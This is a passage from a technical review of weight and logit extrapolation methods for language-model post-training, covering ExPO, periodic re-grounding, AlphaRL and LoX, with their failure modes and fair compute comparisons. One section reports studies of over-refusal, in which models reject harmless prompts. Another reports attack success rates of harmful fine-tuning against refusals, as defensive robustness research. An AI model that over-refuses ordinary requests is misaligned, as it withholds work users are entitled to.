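It is less obvious why combining extrapolation with contrastive decoding should help. If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, extrapolation would add αd to the second checkpoint's logits, where d is the difference between the two checkpoints' logits, and EpiCoDe would add α(1 + λ)d. Apart from its filter on unlikely tokens, EpiCoDe would then be extrapolation with a larger α, which the validation search could have found without a second model. The extra gain must therefore come from nonlinearity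 in the network, the filter, or a coarse search over α. EpiCoDe's advantage over weight extrapolation alone was statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of the twelve model-task pairings.

EpiCoDe adds no training, but it runs two models for every token it generates, whereas a third epoch of training would use extra compute only once. The main results don't include a third epoch, so they can't show whether extrapolation works better than further training. They also come from tasks with correct answers, and supervised training on such tasks changes the weights differently from preference training.

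### Skipping steps in reinforcement learning

The most direct comparisons with continued training come from RLVR, where a program checks the answers. Wang and colleagues found that weights change almost linearly during these runs, which suggests that a developer could predict a later checkpoint from two earlier ones. They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using checkpoints from steps 0 and 300. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was highest when they extrapolated to about step 900 (α = 2). It fell when they went further, because errors in the estimated direction grow with distance.

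They therefore alternated extrapolation with training, a method they call periodic re-grounding. They trained the model for a block of steps, moved its weights ahead as far as a chosen number of further steps would at the same average pace, and resumed training from there. Each new block of training corrects the direction before the next extrapolation.

The next table compares runs with the same number of real training steps. The scores are averages over two years of AIME, the MATH500 problem set and the LiveCodeBench programming tests.

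| Real training steps | Standard training | With re-grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 43.5% | 45.6% |
| 800 | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 45.8% | 46.8% |

After 800 real steps, the run with jumps had a higher average score than the standard run after 1,200. Extrapolating the 200-step run by another 200 steps gave about the same score as 400 standard steps. The improvement was in mathematics, while programming scores rose in two of the four comparisons and fell in the other two.

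These differences are small for single runs. Three of the runs alternated 100 steps of training with jumps of 100 steps, but the 400-step run alternated 300 steps of training with jumps of 600. Wang and colleagues selected the schedule for each training length, and the step counts don't include any compute used to try several schedules.

The reported speedup of 6.1 times applies to one target, 38% accuracy on the 2024 AIME. Standard training reached it in 1,100 steps, while a run that jumped 100 steps after every 20 needed 180 real steps. Its jumps covered another 800 or 900, for a total of roughly 1,000, so the skipped steps again helped about as much as real ones.

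For a target of 40%, the speedup was only 1.6 times. That run trained for 900 steps and skipped about 900 more, but matched only about 1,440 steps of standard training. By this rough count, each skipped step contributed about two thirds as much as a real one. Extrapolation may become less useful as a run approaches its best result, which would be expected if the path bends or progress slows.

A higher learning rate would also cover more distance per step, but Wang and colleagues found that raising it from 1e-6 to 1e-5 lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 32%. They explain that each gradient points almost entirely away from the run's overall direction, so a larger rate mostly amplifies noise, whereas a jump follows the average of many steps. ExPO likewise did better than higher learning rates in DPO. However, a tenfold increase is large, and the control doesn't show how a rate two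 or three times as high would have done.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the logits of two checkpoints, which averaged 46.7% on the four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for standard training. They suggest that logit extrapolation continues the stable progress of earlier training and avoids the damage that can occur late in a run. Like other logit mixtures, it needs two models at inference. The standard run scored 17.9% on LiveCodeBench in this comparison but 27% to 29% in the re-grounding tests, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable.

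### A separate step for each weight matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, extrapolate only part of the weight change. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, each the product of one column and one row, ordered from largest to smallest. Cai and colleagues kept only the largest of these components from the change that reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix, and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. Adding these scaled components to the base model recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average. Models trained by SFT or distillation (learning from another model's answers) needed many more components.

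Their method, AlphaRL, uses this single component to predict the end of a run. For each weight matrix, it fits a linear relation between the component at several early checkpoints and those checkpoints' accuracy on MATH-500, then solves for the component that corresponds to the target accuracy. The method needs no reward model.

Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy and set the target to 1, but a developer who stops early doesn't know that final accuracy and would have to guess it. MATH-500 is also one of the six benchmarks in the evaluation.

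Cai and colleagues tested AlphaRL on Qwen3-8B-Base with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. The averages below are recalculated from the six published benchmark scores because some of the published averages don't match those scores.

| Checkpoint | DAPO | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of steps | 40.5 | 39.4 | 39.1 |
| 10% of steps, with AlphaRL | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| 40% of steps | 46.2 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
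| 40% of steps, with AlphaRL | 53.3 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| All steps | 53.4 | 51.5 | 51.2 |

The paper's main claim is a speedup of up to 2.5 times with more than 96% of the final performance. By the recalculated averages, AlphaRL at 40% of the steps reached almost 100% of the full run's score with DAPO and 95% with GRPO and RLOO. These percentages overstate the method's benefit, because the checkpoints at 40% of the steps already had 86% to 91% of the full score without it. AlphaRL achieved 99% of the remaining improvement with DAPO, 59% with GRPO and 44% with RLOO.

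The shortfall was largest on some of the hardest problems. With RLOO, AlphaRL raised the 40% checkpoint's score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 17.9%, while training to the end raised it to 27.5%. The later steps of that run apparently taught the model something that its early direction did not yet include.

Scaling up the change in a finished reasoning model did not help. When Cai and colleagues varied the size of the rank-1 component, performance peaked at about 0.7 times the full change and then levelled off. In the chat models, reward-model scores were often higher at 1.5 times the full change. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they are another reason not to treat ExPO's gains as proof that finished models in general are undertrained.

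### Checked answers and human preferences

Developers can extrapolate more safely in RLVR than in preference training because they can check answers to mathematics problems for correctness. If a jump goes too far, accuracy on held-out problems falls and the developer can shorten the jump. In preference training, the check is usually a learned reward model's score. If the model scores the answers too highly, for instance because they are getting longer, the search will choose too large an α.

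Online RLHF should also allow periodic training between jumps, using fresh answers and scores. This training would correct errors in the estimated direction, but not errors in the reward model. Those would push each block of training the same way, and each jump would move the policy further that way.

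## When extrapolation fails

An extrapolated model can be worse than the checkpoint it came from. The step may be too long, the task vector may contain a flaw, training may already have gone too far, or the two checkpoints may be the wrong pair. Searching over α solves only the first problem, because α changes how far the weights move but not the direction they move in. Even a well-chosen α can damage abilities that the search doesn't measure.

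### Steps that are too long

Zheng and colleagues found that when α is too large, the reward falls sharply and the answers turn into gibberish or never end. The first-order argument does not account for this, since it implies that quality keeps rising with α.

The earlier formula for mixing output probabilities suggests how extrapolation can keep a model from ending its answer. Suppose that, at a natural stopping point, the SFT model gives the end-of-answer token a probability of 90%, and that preference training lowers this to 80% because people like slightly longer answers. If the logits change linearly with the weights, and all other tokens count as a single alternative, an α of 2.5 lowers the probability to about 35% and an α of 5 to about 6%. The model then usually keeps writing past the point where it should have stopped.

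No single value of α is safe for every model. The Zephyr checkpoint from 5% of the way through its run did best at α = 25, but in *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a LLaMA-2-7B model gave coherent refusals at α = 1 and broken text at α = 1.25. That model was trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers.

The two task vectors probably differ greatly in length. The LLaMA run made three passes over 65,600 pairs, or about 1,540 steps, at ten times the Zephyr learning rate. The product of steps and peak learning rate is about 32 times as large for the LLaMA run as for the full Zephyr run. This ratio overstates the difference in length because the LLaMA run also had a stronger KL penalty, but it shows why a developer can't copy α from one model to another.

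### Flaws in the task vector

A task vector contains everything that training changed, and extrapolation multiplies all of it by 1 + α. To test the effect on a known flaw, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, which made it easier for a short run to learn a length bias. Extrapolation then raised the reward of the 20% checkpoint by only 0.06, compared with 1.71 in the original experiment, and did not improve the 40% checkpoint's reward.

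A small example shows how a bias can cancel the whole gain from extrapolation. Let s = 1 + α, and suppose the useful part of the task vector adds s to quality while the bias subtracts cs². The harm grows faster than the benefit because a very long answer is much worse than a slightly long one. Quality peaks at s = 1/(2c). With c = 0.1, the best α is 4, and extrapolating raises quality from 0.9 to 2.5. With c = 0.5, the best α is zero.

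c grows with the square of the bias, so slightly more than doubling the bias moves the example from the first case to the second. Both trained models are better than the SFT model here (0.9 and 0.5, against zero), so an improvement during training doesn't show that moving further in the same direction will help.

Zheng and colleagues found support for this point when they varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, in the 20% run. AdaGrad gave the weakest trained model, with a reward of 3.42, but the best extrapolated one, at 6.25. RMSprop gave the best trained model but the weakest extrapolated one. The default optimiser, AdamW, gave 4.37 before extrapolation and 6.08 after.

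The final gap between AdaGrad and AdamW is too small to mean much, but AdaGrad started almost a point behind. A developer who compares several checkpoints and extrapolates only the best one could therefore discard the most promising candidate.

AdaGrad's steps shrink during training because it divides each update by a running total of past gradients. By a rough calculation, 96 steps of AdaGrad move the weights about a fifth as far as 96 steps of AdamW at the same learning rate. This would explain the low reward before extrapolation. It also gives the early updates more influence over the direction, which may help if later updates depend more on mislabelled or unusual pairs, though nobody has tested that explanation.

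### Runs that have already gone too far

Extrapolation did not improve a model trained for three epochs on the same fifth of the data. Storm-7B, a publicly released chat model, collapsed at α = 0.1, the smallest value in the usual search. Zheng and colleagues attribute these failures to too much prior training, which overfits a model to its preference data and leaves a task vector that no longer points towards better answers. They did not test this explanation separately.

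The three-epoch model's reward fell between the second and third epochs, so the model had probably passed the best point on its path. A longer step in the same direction would then do further harm, even without a length bias.

Storm-7B is harder to explain this way. In the toy model of shortfall, a run that ends exactly at the optimum loses only 1% of its gain at α = 0.1. A collapse after such a small relative step suggests that the task vector was very long, that the model was close to a sharp drop in quality, or that the supposed starting checkpoint was not the real one. Comparing earlier checkpoints from the same run could distinguish between these possibilities.

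The number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how far a model can be extrapolated. Perin and colleagues trained their LLaMA model for three epochs and a Mistral 7B model for one, on the same number of pairs. When they extrapolated only the largest components of the weight change, the LLaMA model remained coherent at an α of 1.25, but the Mistral model produced nonsense beyond 0.5.

### The wrong pair of checkpoints

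ExPO assumes that θ1's preference training started from θ0. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues broke this assumption in four ways and tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5.

| θ0 | θ1 | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | its instruction-tuned version | pre-trained and SFT | reward fell |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SFT from different base models | collapse |
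| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5 0106 | separate SFT runs, same base | no benefit |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B, both chat versions | separate RLHF runs, same base | no benefit |

Different base models may lie in different low-loss regions, so the line between their weights may pass through useless models. For separate runs from one base, Zheng and colleagues suggest quality may peak between the two models and fall again before θ1. Extrapolating past θ1 would then lower quality further, even if θ1 is the better model. Gemma's developers did not disclose whether the two chat models started from the same SFT checkpoint.

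Zheng and colleagues say extrapolation failed for the pre-trained and SFT pair because SFT does not train directly for human preference. The distance between the two models' weights may matter as much. If that SFT run moved the weights as far as Zephyr's did, an α of only 0.1 would add nearly three times the distance of Zephyr's whole DPO run. Extrapolation can still work with supervised training, since Tao and colleagues improved most of their runs by extrapolating between consecutive checkpoints of one short fine-tuning.

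Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report a similar failure with newer models. They mixed the weights of pre-trained models with those of the released instruction-tuned versions, mainly in the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Extrapolating past the instruction-tuned model degraded performance "catastrophically", so they only interpolated. The pre-trained model is therefore a poor substitute when the SFT checkpoint is unavailable.

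### A larger alignment tax

Even when extrapolation raises the reward, it can worsen the damage that preference training has done to other abilities. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolation usually amplified the changes that training had made to these abilities. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose further, while scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell further.

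The 2024 results for the twelve released models are more mixed. TruthfulQA scores rose for all twelve, by 2.0 points on average. GSM8K scores rose for six and fell for six, with the largest loss, 7.7 points, in llama3-8b-iter. That model's MT-Bench score rose by 0.37, so a chat benchmark alone would not have revealed the GSM8K loss.

Two gains on GSM8K look suspicious. Extrapolation raised zephyr-7b-alpha from 14.0% to 28.3% and zephyr-7b-beta from 11.4% to 27.3%, the latter with an α of only 0.1. A step that small is unlikely to more than double a model's mathematical ability. It may instead have changed how the model formatted its answers, which can affect an automatic scorer. These two gains account for about 60% of the average improvement across all twelve models and six tests, so the average is weak evidence that extrapolation leaves other abilities intact.

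An industrial test shows the same amplification on a task that the reward did not cover. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased model that Gnani, a company working on Indian languages, trained by reinforcement learning against a judge model. Its coding and knowledge scores improved, but when asked to copy a short answer from a passage, it now tended to put the answer in a sentence. This lowered its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its words and the expected ones.

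The researchers then tried to repair the loss by moving the weights. Averaging the model equally with its parent recovered 41% of the loss, while extrapolation added to it on every benchmark:

| Benchmark | F1 points lost in training | Further points lost by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English | 38.3 | 23.4 |
| XQuAD, Indian languages | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| IndicQA | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| XorQA, Indian languages | 24.5 | 8.5 |

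The additional losses ranged from 24% to 61% of the original damage, depending on the benchmark. If the damage had grown in proportion to distance, this percentage would have been the same on every benchmark. A developer can therefore expect an existing weakness to get worse, but can't calculate by how much from α alone. These are the company's own figures, and the passage that reports them doesn't give the step size.

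### Refusals and resistance to fine-tuning

Extrapolation might make a model safer by strengthening its refusals. *LoX* tests this most directly, but it measures how well refusals survive later fine-tuning. The models it used already resisted all or nearly all the harmful requests in its test, so the test could show little immediate improvement.

Perin and colleagues first applied singular value decomposition to the change that DPO had made to each weight matrix. For the main LLaMA model, the six largest components were enough to restore its refusals. LoX keeps the whole DPO change and extrapolates only those components:

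W = W0 + ΔW + α · Pk(ΔW)

Here W0 is the matrix before DPO, ΔW is the change, and Pk keeps the k largest components of ΔW. The main tests used k = 6 and α = 1.25. After extrapolating, the researchers fine-tuned the model on other data and sent it 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Later fine-tuning data | Attack success without LoX | With LoX |
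|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly instructions | 52% | 7% |
| 10 examples teaching total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

The models remained useful after fine-tuning, so the low attack rates on these tasks don't simply reflect a loss of capability. Mathematics accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without, and helpfulness after training on Dolly was slightly higher with LoX.

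Ordinary extrapolation of all the components was less reliable. Against the obedience examples, it reduced attack success from 84.7% to 51% at α = 0.5 but left it unchanged at α = 1. LoX was also unpredictable on this attack. With α = 0.5 and six components, attack success rose to 97.6%, and three repeats at the recommended α gave 12%, 38% and 77%. On a LLaMA model trained on fewer preference pairs, LoX raised the same attack's success from 69.3% to 81.3%.

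Perin and colleagues suspect that the smaller components contain noise, which would explain why full extrapolation breaks the text sooner. Full extrapolation also moves the weights much further at the same α. The ten largest components account for about 39% of the norm of the main model's weight change, so extrapolating six of them with an α of 1.25 lengthens the whole change by at most about 27%, while extrapolating everything lengthens it by 125%. Full extrapolation with an α near 0.27 would be a fairer comparison, but the smallest α tested was 0.5.

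A damaged model can also look safe when judged by attack success rate, because a model that answers every request with gibberish or "No" scores zero. Before any later fine-tuning, LoX lowered the main model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale of 1 to 5, and full extrapolation at the same α lowered it to 1.53. In the published examples, refusals shrink to a word or a short sentence before the text breaks down.

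Neither *LoX* nor the ExPO experiments measured over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but indirect evidence gives reason for concern. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that over-refusal appears early in safety fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned models rejected more than 20% of harmless prompts that seemed toxic. A model from a short training run may therefore already over-refuse before a developer extrapolates its weights.

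Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations instead of its weights. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between the two rates was largest at intermediate strengths. If weight extrapolation behaves similarly, a search that only rewards refusing harmful prompts will choose too large an α.

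However, applying more of a safety update does not always increase refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), copying more weight blocks from safety-trained models into their counterparts without that training sometimes reduced refusals of malicious prompts. Extrapolation changes the size of an update rather than which blocks receive it, but this result is another reason to test refusals directly.

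The effect could also depend on what preference training taught. HH-RLHF includes examples of harmless behaviour, while a dataset that mainly rewards helpfulness could teach a model to comply more readily. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often ExPO's chat models comply with harmful requests before and after extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues warn that a more useful model may also help malicious users, and recommend further safety training before deployment.

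### Calibration and diversity

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, calculated by grouping answers by confidence. Post-training tends to widen this gap. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Hu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven pre-trained models and 0.33 to 0.66 for their instruction-tuned versions, which were more confident but about as accurate.

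Extrapolation would probably increase this overconfidence. In the earlier example, preference training raised an answer's probability from 50% to 80%. If the logits were linear in the weights, extrapolating with an α of 2.5 would raise it to 99.2% without making the answer any more likely to be correct.

Hu and colleagues also found that calibration can change quickly near the trained model. With Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks, moving a tenth of the way back to the pre-trained model reduced ECE from 0.198 to 0.074, while accuracy stayed about the same. A step in the opposite direction might raise ECE just as quickly. But their models had gone through SFT as well as preference training, so the result is weak evidence of what a short step along a DPO task vector would do.

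The same sharpening should make repeated answers to a prompt more alike. Hu and colleagues found less diversity in an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model than in mixtures of that model and its pre-trained version, and in the WARP experiments, answers became more similar as KL grew. Neither study measured diversity after ExPO. Nobody appears to have directly measured calibration after extrapolating from an SFT checkpoint past a DPO or RLHF model either, so the effects on diversity and calibration remain predictions.

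### Checks before using an extrapolated model

Most of these failures show up in tests that take far less compute than another training run. The reward score that selected α cannot serve as the only test. A user can check an extrapolated model as follows:

1. Confirm from the training records that θ1 started from θ0, and measure the distance between them. A difference as large as that of a typical SFT run calls for much smaller values of α.
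2. Score a few models between θ0 and θ1. If quality dips on the way or peaks before θ1, the checkpoints may be the wrong pair or the run may have gone too far.
3. Start with small values of α and continue until the score falls. At each value, record the average length, the share of answers that reach the token limit, and the amount of repetition. If quality collapses just beyond the best α, choose a smaller one.
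4. Ask θ1 for answers as long as the extrapolated model's, then have people or a different judge compare the two. If the advantage disappears, a length instruction could have replaced extrapolation.
5. Test θ0, θ1 and the extrapolated model on abilities that the reward ignores, such as mathematics, exact answer formats and other languages. Anything that became worse between θ0 and θ1 needs particular attention.
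6. Send the model harmful requests along with harmless ones that use similar words. Count refusals, useful answers and incoherent answers separately. If others will fine-tune the model, repeat the test after a small fine-tuning run.
7. Measure ECE on questions with known answers, and sample several answers to each open-ended prompt to see how much they differ.

The safety test needs more prompts than a quick quality check. If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds, the true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With no successes in 1,000 requests, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

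## Comparing these methods with further training at equal cost

ExPO replaces training steps, and rewarded soups replace whole runs. Model soups, WARM and WARP use more training than a single run to produce a better model. The table lists how much training each of the five methods uses, in units of one full-length policy run of the kind that method was compared with.

| Method | Policy training, in full runs | What else it needs | Control |
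|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup | every run of a hyperparameter search (72 in the main test) | a held-out evaluation of each candidate average | best single run of the same search |
| Rewarded soup, two rewards | 2, for any number of compromises | two reward models, and scores for each mix | a separate run for each compromise |
| WARM | about 1.2 | ten reward-model runs, six of them in the average | policy trained with the best single reward model |
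| WARP, three iterations | about 5.1 | one reward model and a choice of η | one 9,000-step run |
| ExPO from 20% of the steps | about 0.25, including the search for α | a ready-made reward model | one full run, with and without its own search for α |

Zheng and colleagues compared ExPO with a run that took four times as much compute. A control with equal compute would be plain DPO for a quarter of the steps. They didn't train that model, but interpolating linearly between their results at 20% and 40% gives an LC win rate of about 13.3%, eight points below the extrapolated model's 21.3%. ExPO therefore clearly beats the default recipe at equal compute. A recipe tuned for short runs would be harder to beat. Higher learning rates closed more than half of the gap in reward, and nobody tried combining them with other values of β.

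### Where longer DPO training stops helping

A longer run is a strong control only while quality is still rising. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, loosely constrained models peaked a quarter of the way through an epoch, or at about step 180 of 720 (92,000 pairs at 128 per step). The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 steps, so these models peaked roughly 30 steps after it reached its maximum. The timing is approximate because the researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, on 256 prompts each.

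The decline also depended on model size and the loss function. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO's squared loss it declined little or not at all.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss not determining how much probability goes to answers nobody has judged. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference model gives equal probability to those two, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can do this by giving each 50%, or by giving almost all the probability to the third, unjudged answer and splitting the rest equally. Real prompts have far more unjudged answers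 than judged ones. In a small artificial task, DPO, IPO and a third method all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. This would explain how answers can get worse while the loss looks good.

In newer models, too, performance can peak during preference tuning. *Olmo 3* reports that performance rose to a point that depended on the task, and that further tuning then hurt it. The team therefore tuned the number of preference pairs along with the learning rate, and settled on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, depending on the model.

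*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how the peak depends on β. The method extends DPO from single pairs to groups of good and bad answers, and the researchers measured performance on mathematics every 100 steps. The table compares their weakest and strongest penalties for one variant.

| β | Best step, out of 1,139 | Mathematics average at that step | At the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
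| 2 | 500 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 15 | 1,100 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

These values of β are much larger than Zephyr's 0.01 because the loss divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length. For a 300-token answer, they correspond to roughly 0.007 and 0.05 in ordinary DPO.

The best scores are nearly equal, so in this case β had little effect on how good the model could get. It did have a large effect on when to stop training and on how much worse the model got if training stopped too late.

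β also affects how fast DPO learns, which complicates tuning. Let Δ be the policy's gain in log-probability for the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has size β · σ(−βΔ). *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when this falls below some tolerance τ, which gives a final value of

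Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start and the policy never moves. By this formula, Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β grows further. Lowering β to weaken the penalty therefore lets the policy move further only up to a point, and the paper reports the same rise and fall in trained models. Its experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model used plain gradient descent. The effect is probably weaker with AdamW, which Zephyr used, because AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Even so, a fair control must tune β and run length together.

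### The best checkpoint of the control run

For the run with β = 2 in the table above, a hypothetical merging method that scored 49 would beat the last checkpoint by 2.5 points but lose to the checkpoint at step 500 by 1.6. A developer might therefore match or exceed a method's improvement over an over-trained endpoint by going back to an earlier checkpoint. Ramé and colleagues note that developers of RLHF models typically use early stopping to choose a point on the run, so the endpoint isn't the usual choice.

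ExPO's main control doesn't seem to have this fault. Its LC win rate rose with each increase in training length tested, from 8.7% for the SFT model to 17.3% after the full epoch. If anything, the full run may have been too short. With a fifth of the data, a second epoch raised the reward and a third epoch lowered it, so a second epoch on all the data might have helped too. That would take the control to about 24 GPU-hours. A better result from the control would weaken the claim that ExPO beats full training, but the longer run would make ExPO's saving in GPU-hours look larger.

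If a suitable reward model exists, a developer can stop early by scoring a few saved checkpoints, which takes about half a GPU-hour, as does the search for α. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* is too pessimistic in this case, because it rules out early stopping on the grounds that a developer cannot monitor the win rate during training.

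Selecting by validation loss is much worse. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β. They rated each combination on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On chat benchmarks, the combination with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average, and it was the worst one for the smallest model.

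The same experiments show how much a comparison can depend on the control's settings. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination of settings was about 295 Elo points ahead of the worst, a win rate of 84.5% in direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst combinations fell below the SFT model. Good settings didn't transfer reliably to other model sizes or datasets, so a merging method can look impressive because the control used settings copied from another model.

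The best settings for chat quality at 4 billion parameters were a learning rate of 4e-7 and a β of 0.01, close to Zephyr's learning rate of 5e-7 and identical to its β. This is weak evidence that the settings for ExPO's control were reasonable, since the model and data were different.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can mislead, because some checkpoints score well by luck. In *GroupDPO*, the run with β = 15 lost 1.5 points in its last 39 steps, after step 1,100. So few steps are unlikely to have damaged the model that much, and the step-1,100 score was the highest of about a dozen, so it was probably partly luck. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect by splitting the evaluation questions in half. Across 75 training runs, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points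 on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other.

Those were supervised runs, which may have had no real peak. Selection should help more when quality falls by four points, as it did with β = 2. In either case, the final score has to come from prompts that weren't used to make the choice. Zheng and colleagues met this condition for α, which they chose on UltraFeedback prompts and tested on AlpacaEval. They didn't meet it for the length of the short run, since the 20% run stands out by its AlpacaEval score.

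### Selecting before or after averaging

The checkpoints that are best alone aren't necessarily the best ones to average. In the toy model of shortfall and noise, suppose that shortfall adds 0.10 to the expected squared distance from the optimum for shorter runs, and noise adds 0.05. For longer runs, shortfall adds 0.02 and noise adds 0.16. The table gives the totals, where lower is better.

| | One run | Average of four runs |
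|---|---|---|
| Shorter runs | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Longer runs | 0.18 | 0.06 |

A single shorter run beats a single longer one, but the average of the longer runs is clearly better because most of their error is noise, which averaging reduces. Choosing the run length by comparing single runs would therefore wrongly favor shorter runs.

In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real networks. They trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which human annotators had mislabeled different shares of the images. After each epoch, they averaged the weights of all the checkpoints so far. They stopped either at the epoch where the single model did best on validation data or at the epoch where the average did best.

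| Wrong labels | Error of the single model | Average, stopped at the single model's best epoch | Average, stopped at its own best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.75% | 9.09% | 9.10% |
| 9% | 19.20% | 17.08% | 16.95% |
| 17% | 28.63% | 27.13% | 24.84% |
| 40% | 46.84% | 46.12% | 44.14% |

The choice of stopping epoch made no difference with clean labels, but with 40% of the labels wrong, stopping at the epoch where the average performed best raised the gain from 0.7 to 2.7 points.

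The single model's predictions changed about twice as often from one epoch to the next on mislabelled examples as on correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of this instability and so, as with WARM, suppresses much of what the network has memorised from wrong labels. The average therefore keeps improving after the single model has peaked.

Ranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 8,850 chat conversations for up to six epochs. The single model's error in predicting the next token was 32.8%. Averaging cut the error to 30.8% when they stopped training at the best epoch for the single model, and to 29.7% when they stopped at the best epoch for the average.

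Preference labels are noisy too, so the same reversal could well occur in DPO or RLHF. It may be smaller, because preference runs often last a single epoch, which gives a model less opportunity to memorise wrong labels, and because their learning rate usually decays, so late checkpoints differ little. On satellite images, Ranjan and colleagues found that a constant learning rate gave the worst single models and the best averages. Nobody appears to have published a test of the two orders of selection on preference-trained checkpoints.

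ExPO shows a related reversal. The 40% checkpoint was better than the 20% checkpoint before extrapolation but worse after it. Noise can't explain this in quite the same way, because extrapolation amplifies noise, but here too the developer should compare checkpoints after extrapolating.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges of late pre-training checkpoints. The plain average of all 13 checkpoints from the final stretch ranked first overall, ahead of an average of three chosen by evaluation, which hints that weaker checkpoints can be worth including. However, the margins were tiny, and the best single checkpoint had slightly higher English accuracy than the 13-checkpoint average (77.39 against 77.28).

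Selecting after averaging needs more evaluations but no more training. With one run, the developer evaluates one running average per epoch. With eight runs of six epochs, choosing a separate stopping point for each run would give about 1.7 million combinations to evaluate. Ranjan and colleagues used the same epoch for every run, which reduces the number to six.

### A fair test

Based on the compute use that Zheng and colleagues report, a fair test of ExPO in the Zephyr setting could give each side 20 GPU-hours. The training-only side would try four combinations of learning rate and β for a fifth of the steps each, which takes about 10 GPU-hours. It would then continue the most promising run to the end, which takes another 9.5, and use the last half a GPU-hour to score four saved checkpoints. The ExPO side could do six short runs with different settings, each with its own search for α, and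 use the remaining two GPU-hours for a finer search. Both sides would use the same reward model and development prompts.

Stopping three of the four trial runs early is reasonable because Mahadik and colleagues found that partial runs give useful rankings after about 20% to 30% of training. Testing on a model below a billion parameters would need less compute but be less reliable. When they replaced the judge model with one from a different developer, the old and new rankings of DPO settings correlated at 0.90 or higher for models of 1.7 billion parameters and above, but at −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

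The final judge should have had no role in training or selection, and the control's answers should match the extrapolated model's in length. Agreement between judges is not enough, because two judges can share a bias toward long answers. The whole procedure, including the tuning, should also be repeated with different seeds. If its results vary with a standard deviation of two points, five repetitions of each side give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. These repetitions would take 200 GPU-hours in total, far less than the 11,849 that Mahadik and colleagues used.

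The comparison also needs a measure of success chosen in advance. At 4 billion parameters, the learning rate that gave the best chat scores was a fifth of the one that gave the best scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. A control tuned for chat may therefore score below the merged model on mathematics for reasons unrelated to merging, so both models need the same target and the same tests of other abilities and of refusals.

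For WARP, the equal-compute control would be a single run of up to 46,000 steps with a moving reference. The developer would then pick the best checkpoint and interpolate it back towards θ0. For WARM, the control would be one larger reward model trained with the combined compute of the ten small ones.

The next table shows how the main published comparisons measure up.

| Condition | Model soup | Rewarded soup | WARM | WARP | ExPO |
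|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more compute than the control | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Same reward model or selection data for both sides | yes | yes | does not apply | yes | partly |
| Well-tuned control | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly |
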